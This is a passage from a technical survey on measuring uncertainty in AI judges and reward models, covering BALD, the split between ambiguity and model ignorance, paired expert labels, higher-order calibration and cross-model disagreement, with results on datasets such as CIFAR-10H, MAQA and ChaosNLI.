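*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical to compute BALD for neural reward models. InfoGain, an earlier version of the score for preferences, was limited to small models such as linear ones. The new method samples plausible neural networks by letting them vary only within a much smaller space. Its annotators compare trajectories (recorded sequences of behaviour) rather than text.

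*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) includes a test on text. The method uses the reward model's uncertainty to pick the pair of answers likely to be most informative, and updates the model after every 200 comparisons. With both 1,400 and 3,500 training comparisons, the resulting reward model predicted preferences more accurately than one trained in the standard way. The evidence is limited because the 1,400-comparison result averages only three runs and the model was tiny. Its 6 million trainable parameters were 16% of the total, which implies a total of about 38 million, while current language models have billions.

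These tests compare accuracy at a fixed number of labels, so they show that a team can get a better reward model from the same number of labels. They don't show what percentage of its expert hours the team could save. The digit experiments do provide such figures, but there is little reason to expect a 16% saving on digits to carry over to legal or medical answers.

Narrower questions can also make labels more informative. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), people judge which of two answers has more of a particular quality, and the reward model combines those qualities into a preference. Expected information gain was the best of the selection scores tested. This might suit some contested items, since people who disagree about which necklace answer is better could still agree on which is more concise.

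Other work uses *experimental design*, statistical methods for choosing measurements that make estimates as precise as possible. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a version that fits a linear reward model to a language model's internal representation of each answer, then picks the pairs of answers expected to help estimate the reward model's weights most precisely. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind mostly had worst-case guarantees, and presents one whose guarantee depends on how hard the particular problem is.

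Under the Bradley–Terry formula, though, neither approach automatically avoids evenly split pairs. When little uncertainty remains about the reward difference, BALD is approximately

p(1 − p)σ² / (2 ln 2) bits

where p is the predicted preference for one answer and σ² is the variance of the estimated reward difference. For equal σ², a pair with p = 0.5 scores about five times as high as one with p = 0.95. An even pair is like a balanced scale, where each label says something about which side is heavier. It falls down the ranking only after enough labels on similar pairs have made σ² small. BALD therefore avoids pairs that are known to be contested, and may spend a good many labels finding out which ones those are.

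Samplawski and colleagues tested active learning on an 8-billion-parameter language model that matches graphs to formulas, starting with ten labelled questions and adding ten per round. The Bayesian methods other than Laplace gave better probabilities than standard fine-tuning. But the Bayesian methods selected questions with BALD and the non-Bayesian methods used entropy, so the test can't show whether the score or the model made the difference. Each question also had one correct formula, so there were no contested items to avoid. In a separate test, the Bayesian methods' advantage disappeared as the training data grew, which suggests that they are most useful when labels are scarce.

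### When the score is wrong

A small set of models can miss a possibility. Suppose models holding 10% of the probability would reject a proof that the rest accept. Five models drawn at random would all accept it 59% of the time, and ten would all accept it 35% of the time. In those cases, BALD would be close to zero. Steger and colleagues make the same criticism of typical ensembles of five to ten networks, whose random starting points don't guarantee different predictions. Their method adds a training term that pushes the models apart on unfamiliar inputs.

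Adapters trained on one language model also inherit its mistakes. If that model learned a theorem incorrectly, all ten adapters may confidently accept the same bad proof. Entropy and BALD would then both be low, so the proof would not be selected for expert review. Using base models from different developers might help, to the extent that their mistakes differ. Labelling some outputs at random would also catch a few of these errors and show how common they are.

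The approximation can be worst at the beginning, when a team most needs guidance. In the test by Samplawski and colleagues, the Laplace method did poorly, and they suspect there were too few labels to estimate the shape of its bell curve. In *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021), BALD started with labels from only one class of digit. Its choices became unstable, and with larger batches it sometimes did worse than random selection. Starting with a varied set of labels is an easy precaution.

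Even if an item's score is correct, the model may not learn what the label reveals. Sporring (2026) explains why in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of how people teach image models. An exact Bayesian update turns information about the labels of interest into an equal expected improvement in prediction, but an approximate learner can lose some of it. Fine-tuning a language model is a very approximate update, so after an expert corrects the lemma, the model might memorise that proof and still accept the next one with the same gap.

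BALD also depends on how reliable the labeller is. Suppose two models are certain of opposite verdicts. A label is worth 1 bit if the expert never makes mistakes, 0.53 bits if the expert is wrong one time in ten, and only 0.12 bits if a less qualified labeller is wrong three times in ten. A constant error rate wouldn't change the ranking of items much, but experts probably make more mistakes on long proofs than on short ones. A score that ignores this will overrate long proofs, which also take the most time to review.

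The most serious weakness for expert review is that the second term uses the models' own probabilities to measure ambiguity, and these can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the training data has one label per pair, and two models generalize in opposite ways from the few pairs that resemble the necklace. They might predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the necklace would score 0.53 bits, as the lemma did. Training on several labels per pair should reduce this error, because the models can then learn that people disagree.

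Ignorance can look like ambiguity too. A language model that has never seen the lemma may have learned to give even odds whenever a proof is unfamiliar, and every adapter trained on top of it may do the same. If so, they all predict (0.5, 0.5), and BALD scores the lemma zero, the same as the necklace.

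## When model outputs cannot reveal which kind of uncertainty is present

BALD can confuse genuine ambiguity with model ignorance because it relies on the models' own probabilities. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) shows that the problem extends well beyond BALD. A model's uncertainty is a good guide to its error when a question has one right answer, but when there are several, a model that has learned exactly how people's answers divide can make the same prediction as one that has learned nothing about the question.

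Error here means the gap between the model's prediction, p, and the true distribution of answers, p*. For expert review, p* is the pool's label distribution. Tomov and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

excess error = KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log₂(p* / p)

It is zero when the model predicts the pool's split exactly, and grows as the model gives less probability to labels the pool would choose. Computing it requires knowing p*. Mutual information, which BALD uses, estimates it from the models alone.

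### Questions with one right answer

If everyone in the pool would give the same label, the excess error is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that label, so a split prediction is always poor. For example, if an AI judge's entropy on a proof step is at least 0.47 bits, neither verdict can have a probability above 90%. The excess error is then at least −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, whichever verdict is right. At the maximum entropy of 1 bit, the excess error is also 1 bit.

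Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, since a confident judge can be wrong. But each confident mistake adds so much log loss that a judge with a low average loss can't make many of them. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 bits and the judge is at least 99% sure on 60% of items. Each mistake among those items adds at least 6.6 bits to the total loss, so at most about 7.5% of the confident verdicts can be wrong.

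For ensembles, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so a high value again implies a large error. This explains why uncertainty scores look good on most language-model benchmarks, where each question has a single answer.

### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any prediction over K possible labels, the excess error could be zero or at least log₂ K, depending on the pool. It is zero if the pool divides exactly as the model predicts. It is at least log₂ K if the pool unanimously chooses the label with the lowest predicted probability, because that probability is at most 1/K.

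If a judge predicts 50/50, its excess error is zero for an evenly split pool and 1 bit for a unanimous one. If it predicts 90/10, its excess error is zero for a pool that splits 90 to 10 and 3.3 bits for a pool that unanimously gives the verdict the judge rated at 10%. In each case, any score computed only from the prediction has the same value for both pools, so it cannot distinguish them. Such scores include entropy, the highest probability, and the share of repeated verdicts that match.

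An ensemble can also fail to reveal which kind of uncertainty is present. Suppose three judges grade an answer as good, fair or poor, and each assigns all its probability to a different grade. Mutual information is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the highest possible value. But if the pool divides evenly among the three grades, the average of the three predictions is exactly right, and the excess error is zero.

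Every member of the ensemble is wrong in this counterexample, because each predicts a unanimous pool and the real pool is split. BALD assumes that one of its models is correct. If the pool really were unanimous and equally likely to favour any of the three grades, mutual information would exactly equal the expected excess error. Mutual information can therefore still be useful on ambiguous items, but it depends on an assumption that nobody can check from the models' outputs. The digit experiments probably came close to meeting this assumption, since a network can learn what an ambiguous digit looks like.

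### The test on MAQA and AmbigQA

To see how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of answers. They took two existing sets of questions with several valid answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated each distribution by counting the English Wikipedia passages that mention a question's keywords together with a candidate answer. They used a second model to check that each passage stated the fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the estimated distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They ended up with 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The study set aside ambiguity that a clarifying question could remove.

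The researchers tested three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. They measured concordance, the chance that a score ranks a question with a larger excess error above one with a smaller excess error. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, which has one answer per question. The ranges below cover the six models, except those for mutual information, which cover the two ensembles.

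| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information did well on TriviaQA but was no better than guessing on MAQA. Iterative prompting adds a model's earlier answers to the prompt and measures how much they change the next one. Although meant for questions with several answers, it did little better than plain entropy. The impossibility proof doesn't cover a model's internal activity, which could in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Of the small networks trained to predict the excess error from that activity, a linear one did best on MAQA, with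 a concordance of 0.65.

On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores ranked outputs in the wrong order, with higher entropy where the error was small. A model that has learned how probability is split among several answers should have high entropy, while one that puts all its probability on a single answer has low entropy even though it has missed the others.

Using a larger model doesn't help when questions are ambiguous. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the concordance of entropy from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The drop on AmbigQA was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.65. Small models are often split between answers because they lack knowledge, so their entropy still reflects ignorance. As models learn, more of their entropy comes from real ambiguity, which is also why review queues fill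 with contested items.

After instruction tuning, the models had zero entropy on most questions, including ones with several valid answers. AI judges are usually tuned models, so a judge may return the same verdict twenty times even when the pool is split.

### Are Wikipedia counts the true distribution?

These results can be questioned because Wikipedia counts are a doubtful stand-in for the truth. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time has an excess error of 1.3 bits by this measure, though nobody would mark the answer wrong. The counts are an even worse guide to what a pool of experts would say. Doctors choose a diabetes drug based on the patient, and their choice has little to do with how often Wikipedia mentions metformin.

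Tomov and colleagues reply that an ideal model trained on a body of text would reproduce the frequencies in that text. They also counted the answers again in two other large text collections. The distributions were mostly very close to those from Wikipedia, and the concordances for one of the models changed little. However, all three collections may differ from human judgement in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

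The last check allowed for random error in the counts, which lowered concordance further. This result is largely inconclusive, because errors in the reference distribution would pull even a perfect score towards 0.5. Some of the fall from 0.85 to 0.50 could therefore come from errors in the counts. The impossibility proof doesn't use the counts, so these errors don't affect it. It is still unclear how large the drop would be if real experts had supplied the distributions.

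### Images with many human labels

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the objection by using images that many people have labelled. One set, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The study also used eight image sets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and a set of faces whose ages people had guessed. The researchers treated the annotators' votes as the true distribution, which let them calculate the excess error of each prediction.

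Paplhám and colleagues then compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace method. They asked whether the methods that do best on the practical tasks researchers usually judge them by are also the best at finding predictions with a large excess error. They compared the rankings of the methods using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

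How well methods ranked on active learning was nearly unrelated to how well they ranked by excess error. The correlation was 0.18 on CIFAR-10H and −0.08 on the faces, with a median of −0.06 on the specialist sets that gave stable rankings. Rankings on detecting unfamiliar kinds of image were also nearly unrelated to those by excess error on CIFAR-10H, at 0.18 or less, though the correlation reached 0.64 on the faces. Chance differences between training runs can't explain the weak correlations on CIFAR-10H, where repeating the ranking by excess error with new random seeds gave a correlation of 0.93. A method that wins an active learning benchmark may therefore be poor at showing a team which of its judge's verdicts are wrong.

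The two goals differ even with perfect information. Because the researchers knew the votes, they could use the true excess error as the acquisition score. On the specialist sets, this did slightly worse than random selection when the networks had learned from full vote distributions, and about 4% worse when they had learned from one label per image. On the faces, it did 2.8% better than random selection with full vote distributions and 7.5% better with one label per image. On both the specialist sets and the faces, using standard scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally led to better training labels than using the true excess error.

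Excess error describes one item, while the value of a training label depends on how it changes the model's predictions on other items. A model may be badly wrong about a strange image that resembles no others, but correcting it teaches the model little. That image is worth reviewing if experts are correcting individual outputs before people use them, but a typical image may be a better choice if their labels are meant to train the judge.

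These results differ from those of the digit experiments, where 98% of the pool was ambiguous and ranking by entropy failed badly. On most of the datasets here, the images with the highest expected loss also had the most excess error, so mixing the two kinds of uncertainty in one score did less harm.

That overlap shrinks as models improve. When the networks on the specialist sets learned from one label per image, excess error made up a median of 0.59 of their expected loss. When they learned from the full vote distributions, it fell to 0.37, and the correlation between loss and excess error fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one set of tree photographs, the share dropped to 0.23, and how well a method ranked at finding high-loss images was almost unrelated to how well it ranked at finding excess error. A team therefore loses more by treating all uncertainty alike when its judge has better learned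 how the pool of annotators divides.

### How much weight each kind should get

Paplhám and colleagues also work out how a team should combine the two kinds if it could measure both. Suppose the team wants to leave as many items as possible with the judge, subject to two limits. The average expected loss on those items must stay below one threshold, and the average excess error must stay below another. The best rule is to leave an item x with the judge if

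(1 − λ)A*(x) + λE*(x) ≤ τ, with ½ ≤ λ ≤ 1

A* is the loss that would remain if the judge knew the pool's label distribution, E* is the excess error, and τ is a cut-off. The weight λ depends on which limit is harder to meet. At λ = ½ the rule uses total uncertainty, which suits a team that cares only about overall loss, and at λ = 1 it ignores ambiguity.

The expected loss is the sum of aleatoric uncertainty and excess error, so a limit on the loss weights the two equally. A limit on excess error can only add to the weight on excess error, so that weight never falls below a half. The table applies the rule to the three items from the first section, treating their aleatoric and epistemic values as A* and E*.

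| Item | A* | E* | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof step | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Borderline medical answer | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Short or long necklace answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Any weight above a half puts the proof step first in the queue for review and the necklace last.

In practice, a team has only estimates of A* and E*, and current ones add little. Paplhám and colleagues looked at the two datasets where expected loss and excess error differed most clearly. They scored each method by how far it fell short of the best possible rule, with 0 for no shortfall and 1 for a random ordering. The typical method's best weighted sum of its two estimates had shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28, only 4% and 9% better than the better estimate alone.

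### What a second independent label adds

Two independent labels on the same item can show which kind of uncertainty is present when the model's outputs cannot. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of X-rays for which a model puts the chance that the patient needs a cast at 50%. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half the patients may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not need one. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases, because the labels divide evenly in both. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

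The same check works for pools that are nearly unanimous. Suppose the judge gives "valid" a 50% probability on a group of proof steps, while the pool splits 95 to 5 for "valid" on half of them and 95 to 5 against on the rest. Two random experts will disagree on 9.5% of these steps (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), compared with 50% of a group of questions like the necklace. A hundred items with two labels each are enough to tell these groups apart, since the standard error of the disagreement rate is at most 5 percentage points. At the 45 minutes per proof in *QEDBENCH*, the second labels would take 75 hours.

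Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a way of training a model to score individual items. Every training item comes with answers from two people. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. A student who knows the material gains nothing from copying a neighbour, and likewise a model that knows how the pool divides gains nothing from seeing one person's vote. The more the first answer changes the prediction of the second, the less the model knew:

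variance = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the predicted chance that one person answers y, and p(y | y) is the predicted chance that a second person answers y given that the first did. On the proof step, seeing one "valid" should raise the prediction for the next expert from 50% to 90.5%, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5), or about 0.20. On the necklace, the prediction stays at 50%, so the variance is zero.

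Once trained, the model needs no expert answers for new items. It generates an answer, treats it as the first person's, and measures how much its prediction of the second person's answer changes. A team could therefore pay for two labels per item on a sample, then score its whole queue with the model.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, the variance equals the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the pool's true share. Calibrated predictions match observed frequencies, so pairs given a 30% probability occur 30% of the time. If the variance is 0.0005, the pool's true share lies within 10 percentage points of the prediction for at least 95% of such items.

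The researchers tested the paired method on CIFAR-10H, comparing each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error, summed over the ten classes. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 when its actual error was 0.053. The best version of the paired method estimated 0.054 when its actual error was 0.052, and it recognised the images just as accurately. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling part of each picture and adding extra classes. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its actual error rose to 0.148, whereas the paired method estimated 0.153 against an actual error of 0.150. The other methods had also trained on both labels, but as separate examples, so the gain came from learning which labels belonged together.

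There is less evidence on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about digits of π, such as whether a digit is even or how to spell it. When they asked about the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, it gave a low probability to a reply that spelled out "seven". That reply became ten times as likely once the model had seen it as a supposed expert answer. Filtering replies by this kind of change kept no more false statements than the usual methods did. However, the model's predictions about pairs of replies were not fully calibrated, and some malformed replies got meaningless scores. A real AI judge also has to handle far more varied text than this model did.

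Paired labels can also show that experts see facts the model doesn't. In another test, experts crossed a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch that the model could see only half the time. Both experts in each pair knew where the patch was, so one expert's safe route across the lake helped predict the other's. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes over the lake and kept to routes that were always safe. Similarly, if two physicians had a patient's records and the judge did not, the method would treat the judge's uncertainty as ignorance because the physicians' verdicts matched.

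### Higher-order calibration

Even with two labels per item, a group's average disagreement rate can mislead. Suppose the judge can't distinguish proof steps from necklace questions and puts both in one group. The two experts labeling each item will disagree on about 30% of the group. They would disagree on 32% of a group containing only borderline medical answers that each split the expert pool 80 to 20. More labels per item would distinguish the two groups, because most proof steps in the mixed group would show large majorities and the necklace questions would not.

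Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to any number of labels, k. Their model predicts a mixture of label distributions. For example, it might predict that half the items in a group have labels split 95 to 5 and the other half 5 to 95. The model is *higher-order calibrated* if the items that receive this prediction actually divide that way. They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the group's average true ambiguity, and that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the items' average divergence from the group's overall distribution. The proof makes no assumption about what the data look like.

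A team can use this without retraining its model. It can group items that get similar predictions, collect k labels for each item in a sample from each group, and use the observed label splits as the predicted mixture. Two labels per item are enough if the team measures ambiguity by 4p(1 − p), because the average of that quantity is twice the rate at which pairs of labels disagree. Measuring it by entropy requires more labels, and in general the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

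Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H with an ordinary image classifier. They divided the pictures into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and used half of the 10,000 pictures for calibration. The estimates of ambiguity became more accurate with more labels per picture, and going beyond two clearly helped. The pictures with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, but people identified them easily. Most of those with the largest aleatoric share were of poor quality. A few looked clear but had divided the annotators, including one of a cat in someone's arms.

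This approach can require many labels. With two possible verdicts, the worst-case bound is about 1,000 doubly labelled items per group to be 95% sure of recovering the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1. For proofs graded from 0 to 7, it is about 5,600. Estimating a rough disagreement rate takes far fewer, but these figures show why coarse verdicts and a few large groups are more practical when experts are scarce.

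Both methods also require the two labels to be independent. If reviewers see the judge's verdict or each other's labels, they will agree more often, and contested items will look like gaps in the judge's knowledge. The labelled sample must also resemble the queue, because calibration on school proofs may not carry over to research mathematics. Finally, a team cannot collect a second label when the label records a one-time event, such as whether a patient recovered.

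Neither study used its estimates to choose which examples to label for training. Ahdritz and colleagues list active learning as an open question, and the true excess error performed poorly as an acquisition score, which is a reason for caution. The evidence better supports using these methods to find verdicts that an expert would change.

### Disagreement between different models

Comparing several models takes no expert time at all. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the text that models produce, so the method works with commercial models too. They ask one model a question several times, ask other models the same question, and compare the meanings of the answers:

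epistemic score = (average similarity among the model's own answers) − (average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers)

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation, summaries and arithmetic. A larger model judged which answers were correct. Adding this score to the usual measure of a model's own inconsistency identified wrong answers better than inconsistency alone, even when both methods used a total of ten answers per question. The score was most useful when a model kept giving the same answer. Among the 5% of cases where models were most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher scores than right ones.

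The method therefore catches confident mistakes, which an entropy ranking leaves at the bottom of the queue. It doesn't help when a judge splits ten to ten between two verdicts. The judge's verdicts then match each other half the time on average, and match another model's half the time whatever that model says, so the score is always zero.

The score can also raise false alarms on contested items. If one judge always prefers the short necklace answer and the others always prefer the long one, the score reaches its maximum even though no judge has made a mistake. Consistent with this, Hamidieh and colleagues found the score most informative for tasks with a single correct answer. The ensembles that scored 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA also combined models from three developers, so variety alone didn't solve the problem there.

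The comparison models must cover the plausible answers, differ by more than random noise, and be about equally good, because the method gives them equal weight. Models trained on much the same text may not differ enough, because they share mistakes.

Even a varied ensemble may disagree by the wrong amount. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) points out that how much the models disagree depends partly on incidental choices, such as the learning rate or whether every model trains on the same data. Its method uses one number to adjust every model's confidence and another to move the models' predictions closer together or further apart. It picks the pair of values that best predicts held-out labels, and in tests on text classification it cut the log loss by up to 15%.

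Better predictions don't guarantee a correct division between ignorance and ambiguity. For example, two models might give a proof step a 90% and a 10% chance of being valid. Doubling the distance between them on the method's log-odds scale changes those figures to 98.8% and 1.2%. The BALD score rises from 0.53 to 0.90 bits, but the average prediction stays at 50%, so a single label on that step fits both versions equally well. Pairs of labels on similar steps would show which version is more accurate, because two experts should agree 82% of the time under the first and 98% under the second.

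## Using existing labels to find where an AI judge is ignorant

An AI judge may answer 50/50 because experts are split on the item or because it doesn't know what they would say. Labels on other items can help distinguish the two. If experts mostly agreed with each other on earlier items where the judge predicted an even split, its next 50/50 is probably a guess. Lail uses this reasoning to score every item in a queue. The method uses only the judge's answers and labels the team already has, so it works with commercial models. The score is the same quantity as BALD, calculated over possible label distributions instead of plausible models.

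### Counting a prediction as labels

The team asks the judge how the expert pool would divide on an item, rather than for a single verdict. Suppose the judge predicts that 80% would say "valid" and 20% "invalid". A regression estimates how many real labels this prediction is worth, a number that Lail calls the trust, λ. With a trust of five, the prediction counts as four labels for "valid" and one for "invalid". The team then adds any labels that experts have given the item:

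α_j = λq_j + c_j

α₀ = λ + n

Here q_j is the judge's predicted share for label j, c_j is the number of experts who chose that label, and n is the number of labels on the item. The estimated share of the pool is m_j = α_j / α₀. If three experts had all said "invalid", the totals would be four and four, and the estimate would move from 80/20 to 50/50.

The totals also determine how uncertain this estimate is. They define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every way the pool might divide. A small α₀ leaves room for very different pools, while a large one keeps them close to the estimate. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the estimated shares, and its aleatoric part, in bits, is:

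aleatoric = [ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ m_j ψ(α_j + 1)] / ln 2

The rest is epistemic. Statistical software includes the digamma function, ψ. Another formula gives the amount by which one more label should reduce the squared error of the estimate:

value of one label = G / (α₀ + 1)²

G = 1 − Σ m_j² is the chance that two labels drawn from the estimated distribution differ. The table applies the formulas to three items, each with a trust of five.

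| Judge's prediction | Expert labels | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0139 |
| 50/50 | Five for each verdict | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| 80/20 | None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.0089 |

Both 50/50 items have the same entropy, but a label is worth about seven times as much on the item with no labels as on the one with ten (16² / 6² = 7.1). One "valid" label would move the unlabeled item's estimate from 50% to 58%, but the other item's only to 53%. Ranking by entropy can also put items in the wrong order. It places the 80/20 item last, although a label there is worth over four times as much as an eleventh label on the evenly split item.

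The epistemic scores of the two 50/50 items differ by a factor of about three, not seven. This score estimates how wrong the current prediction is, which matters more for deciding whether to withhold an output than for deciding whether to buy a label.

### Estimating the trust

The regression predicts the trust from features of the item, z:

ln λ = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

The features include the judge's stated confidence, the number of labels on the item, and how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded. Another is the item's distance from labelled items in an embedding, a numerical representation that places similar texts close together. Fitting the regression means finding the coefficients, β, that make the existing labels most probable. There are only a few coefficients, so a few hundred labelled items should be enough to fit them.

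The fit depends on how often experts agree with each other. When the judge predicts 50/50 and its trust is λ, two experts should give matching labels with probability (λ/2 + 1) / (λ + 1), which is 58% for a trust of five. On questions like the necklace, experts match half the time, so the fitted trust becomes very large. On proof steps where the pool splits 95 to 5 in one direction or the other, they match 90.5% of the time, and the trust falls to about a quarter of a label. As with the X-rays, these two cases look the same with only one label per item, so a team with no second labels would have to buy some before using the method.

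The lemma and the necklace get the same trust and the same score unless the regression uses some feature that differs between them. Their embedding distances would differ if, for instance, experts had labelled many questions about gifts but few proofs from that branch of mathematics.

The regression also does not correct the prediction itself. Llama 4 Maverick passed far more proofs in *QEDBENCH* than the experts did. Labels on old proofs could lower the trust placed in a judge this lenient, but its predicted pass rate on new proofs would still be too high. A team would have to correct that bias separately.

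### A test with weighted dice

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice. The probabilities of a die's faces stood in for the pool's label distribution, and its rolls stood in for labels. Each die had a description. Some descriptions gave no information, some said only that the die was weighted, and the rest gave more detail about the bias. The judge predicted the results of 100 rolls from the description, and the method then added as many as ten actual rolls.

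The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Sol as the flagship of the series.

The method separated the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true unpredictability, which corresponds to disagreement in a pool. Its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the unpredictability. With more rolls, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, a little below the true value of 0.892.

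This was a favourable test, because the regression was given the kind of description each die had. Real outputs don't come with a marker of how much the judge knows about them. Entropy also did well here (its correlation with the error was 0.57), because the judge predicted equal odds when it knew nothing. The results were too noisy to show which rule for choosing dice to label was best.

Adding the rolls by formula worked about as well as showing them to the judge and letting it revise its own prediction. The reported errors are 0.262 for the formula and 0.258 for the judge, although Lail writes that the formula did better.

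In simulations, the method's advantage over an entropy ranking depended heavily on the features it used. When the judge's accuracy varied from item to item and its stated confidence didn't reflect this, the method captured only 3.6 percentage points more of the best possible gain than the entropy ranking did. When confidence was informative, the advantage was about 50 points. Adding a mediocre measure of familiarity that didn't come from the judge raised the advantage from 3.6 to 23.5 points.

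### Stated confidence and other warning signs

Asking the judge how confident it was, the simplest way to look for its ignorance, produced misleading answers on the dice. When the description gave no information, the judge's error was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its average stated confidence was 90.9 out of 100. When the judge was told only that the die was weighted, its error was almost the same, at 0.54, but its confidence was 0.4. With the most detailed descriptions, its error was 0.007, but its confidence was only 14.8.

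Across all the dice, the judge's errors tended to be slightly larger when it reported higher confidence. It may have been reporting its certainty that equal odds were the best available guess, rather than certainty about the die. Rewording the prompt didn't reveal the judge's ignorance either, because its predicted probabilities for the dice with uninformative descriptions typically varied by only 0.02 percentage points between wordings.

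Other judges' stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether their verdicts match human preferences. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using AUROC, the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models' stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50. GPT-4-turbo did only slightly better, at about 0.55, when *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested it on chat answers and summaries.

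*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) had people and an AI judge decide which of two stories was more like a third, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. When the judge rated its confidence 2 or 3, it agreed with people no more often than chance. When it chose 5 and the people were also confident, they agreed about 95% to 97% of the time. But the judge gave most pairs a 5, so its low ratings could flag only a few pairs.

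The judge's behaviour gives better signals. Badshah and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the probabilities it assigns to the verdicts, which raised AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.82. Jung and colleagues give the judge several sets of example labels, each imitating a different annotator, and check whether its verdicts agree. With GPT-4-turbo, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76.

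Both groups use these signals to decide when to accept the judge's verdict. They use a sample of human labels to set a threshold so that the accepted verdicts meet a target, such as at most 10% errors. With that target, Badshah and colleagues could accept from 25% to 98% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For judges that give numerical scores, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calculates a range that should contain the human score and treats a wide range as a sign of uncertainty.

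None of these systems separates ignorance from ambiguity, and they don't need to if the only goal is to avoid bad verdicts. But the rejected items are a poor choice for expert labeling, because people disagree about them more than about the accepted ones. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels on each pair of chat answers and found that an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on the rejected pairs, compared with 90.2% on the accepted ones.

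*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system that tries to separate the reasons a model is unsure. The model can answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy's definitions are unclear. Senior reviewers get the cases with inconclusive evidence, while unclear definitions lead to policy changes or more training. These answers are the model's own account of why it is unsure, so they could mislead as stated confidence does. They also identify missing information and unclear instructions, which a team can often fix, rather than how a fully informed pool of reviewers would divide.

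### A test on real disagreement

Lail used the ChaosNLI dataset to test whether the epistemic score picks better items to label. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the dataset, which has 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 crowd workers labeled whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so contested items are far more common than in the original data.

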